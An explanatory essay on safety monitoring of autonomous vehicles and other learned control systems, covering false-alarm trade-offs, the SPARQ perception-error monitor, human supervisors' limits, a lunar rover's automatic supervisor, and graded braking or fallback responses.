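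The drop in incidents is good for the drivers behind these cars, but it can't show whether the cars detect hazards better. Suppose a braking system catches 95 of 100 real hazards and brakes needlessly 1,000 times over the same distance. If engineers only raise its braking threshold, it might catch 85 hazards and brake needlessly 100 times. Complaints about needless braking would fall by about 90%, while missed hazards would triple from 5 to 15. Better perception could reduce complaints by the same amount without the extra misses. To distinguish better perception from a higher threshold, a regulator needs the number of missed hazards before and after each update, as well as the number of complaints.

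### Reacting only to errors that matter

Weast's point about disagreeing sensors also applies to perception errors in general. A monitor can avoid many needless interventions by ignoring errors that don't make the car's next manoeuvre unsafe. *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes SPARQ, a monitor built to distinguish these errors from the ones that do.

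SPARQ depends on another monitor to report a possible perception error, such as the estimated position and speed of a vehicle that the car has missed. A full check would then add the missing vehicle to the scene, predict how everyone will move, check whether the planned route is still safe, and look for a better one if it isn't. The researchers found this too slow to run in a moving car, so they ran it offline on many examples and trained a neural network to predict the result directly.

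They made the examples from nuPlan, a collection of real driving recordings. In a typical case, they deleted a vehicle from a recorded scene and let a planner choose possible routes through what was left. They then put the vehicle back and scored each route against a ranked list of rules, with avoiding a collision first, followed by staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and keeping to the speed limit. SPARQ learned to predict the score from the incomplete scene, the planned route and the report of the missing vehicle. If a route scores badly, SPARQ can suggest another.

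On scenes it had not trained on, SPARQ had a false-positive rate of 8.1% and a false-negative rate of 8.5%, and ran 42 times a second. An older approach, reachability analysis, is based on the worst that other drivers could do. Chakraborty and colleagues consider this overly conservative, and SPARQ uses predictions of likely behaviour instead. This should reduce needless braking, but it removes protection against a driver who does something unlikely.

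An error rate of 8% would be far too high if SPARQ were the only monitor and checked every plan. If 1 plan in 1,000 were unsafe, only about 1% of its alarms would be genuine. But the car could instead run SPARQ only after the other monitor has reported a possible miss. If 1 in 10 of those plans were unsafe, 56% of the alarms would be genuine. Using the two monitors in sequence makes each alarm more likely to be genuine, but a hazard gets through if either monitor misses it.

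The experiment tested only the second stage. The researchers supplied the position of the missing vehicle, so the results don't show how well SPARQ would work with a real monitor that reports the wrong position or nothing at all. In the opening example of the car in low sun, SPARQ could help only if something else, such as a radar, had detected the stopped car. SPARQ is also a neural network without a proof, so it can have its own blind spots.

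### Who should have the final say

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes Simplex as separating a learned controller's capability from its authority, so the most capable controller need not have final control. In the Tempe crash, the learned system kept control until a person took over, with less than a second to act.

People are bad at monitoring for failures that are both rare and sudden. If a controller needs human intervention once every 10,000 kilometres and averages 50 km/h, an operator who works 40 hours a week will wait five weeks between emergencies, and must then react within a second or two. As the controller improves, the wait grows longer and the operator gets less practice. Frequent false alarms would keep the operator busy, but could also teach her to ignore them. Uber had moved from two operators per car to one less than five months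 before the crash, according to Fortune, while its competitor Cruise used two. A second person can watch the road while the first deals with a screen, but both can grow inattentive when nothing has gone wrong for weeks.

People respond better to alarms when they have time. Kaczmarek's *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications* presents a lunar rover controller with an automatic supervisor that checks simple rules, such as a speed limit of 0.5 m/s, in less than half a millisecond. If a command would break a rule, the supervisor normally stops the rover and holds it for at least two seconds. A person on Earth could not react that quickly, because a radio signal takes about 2.5 seconds to travel to the Moon and back.

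In the same project, 90 people diagnosed problems from a display modelled on a mission control screen. When the display explained why the network had raised an alarm, their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 88.5%. Their trust in the system also rose, from 2.8 to 4.5 out of 5, although they were still wrong about one case in nine. The study tested diagnosis, so it doesn't show that explanations would help a driver who has one second to brake.

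It seems sensible for the monitor to act at once when waiting could be fatal, and for a person to decide what to do after the immediate danger has passed. The controller should not be able to switch the monitor off. But the case for this much authority also depends on a safe fallback, because a false alarm would trigger it at once.

### When stopping is not safe

A rover moving at half a metre per second can stop almost anywhere, but a car at 50 km/h may have another car 10 metres behind it. If the first car brakes at 6 m/s² and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then also brakes at 6 m/s², the cars will collide unless the gap is at least about 21 metres. If the first car slows at only 2 m/s² and the second driver responds the same way, the gap shrinks by about 3 metres and there is no collision. The gentler response takes 48 metres to stop instead of 16, so it works only if the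 alarm comes early.

A monitor can use this difference by responding in stages. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* suggests that a monitor for a learned system could work like a traffic light instead of giving a single alarm. A car might slow gently when the evidence of a collision is uncertain and brake hard only when the evidence is strong or no time is left. Slowing gently does little harm if the alarm is false, so weaker evidence is enough to justify it. It also shortens the stopping distance if the hazard is real.

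A complete stop is sometimes the wrong goal, as on a railway crossing or in the tunnel that Törngren and colleagues mention. To drive on to a safer place, the car needs working perception, which may be what has failed. The separate channel that triggered the alarm may not be good enough to guide the car there.

Aircraft cannot stop in the air, but a pilot who loses sight of the runway during a landing can usually climb away and try again. Climbing away doesn't require the system that finds the runway, so a false alarm normally wastes only time and fuel, and engineers can make the monitor more sensitive. Each attempt leaves less fuel for another. A small drone with a weak battery may have to land on the first attempt. If its camera network has failed, it needs either another sensor that can find clear ground or a landing site that it chose while the network still worked.
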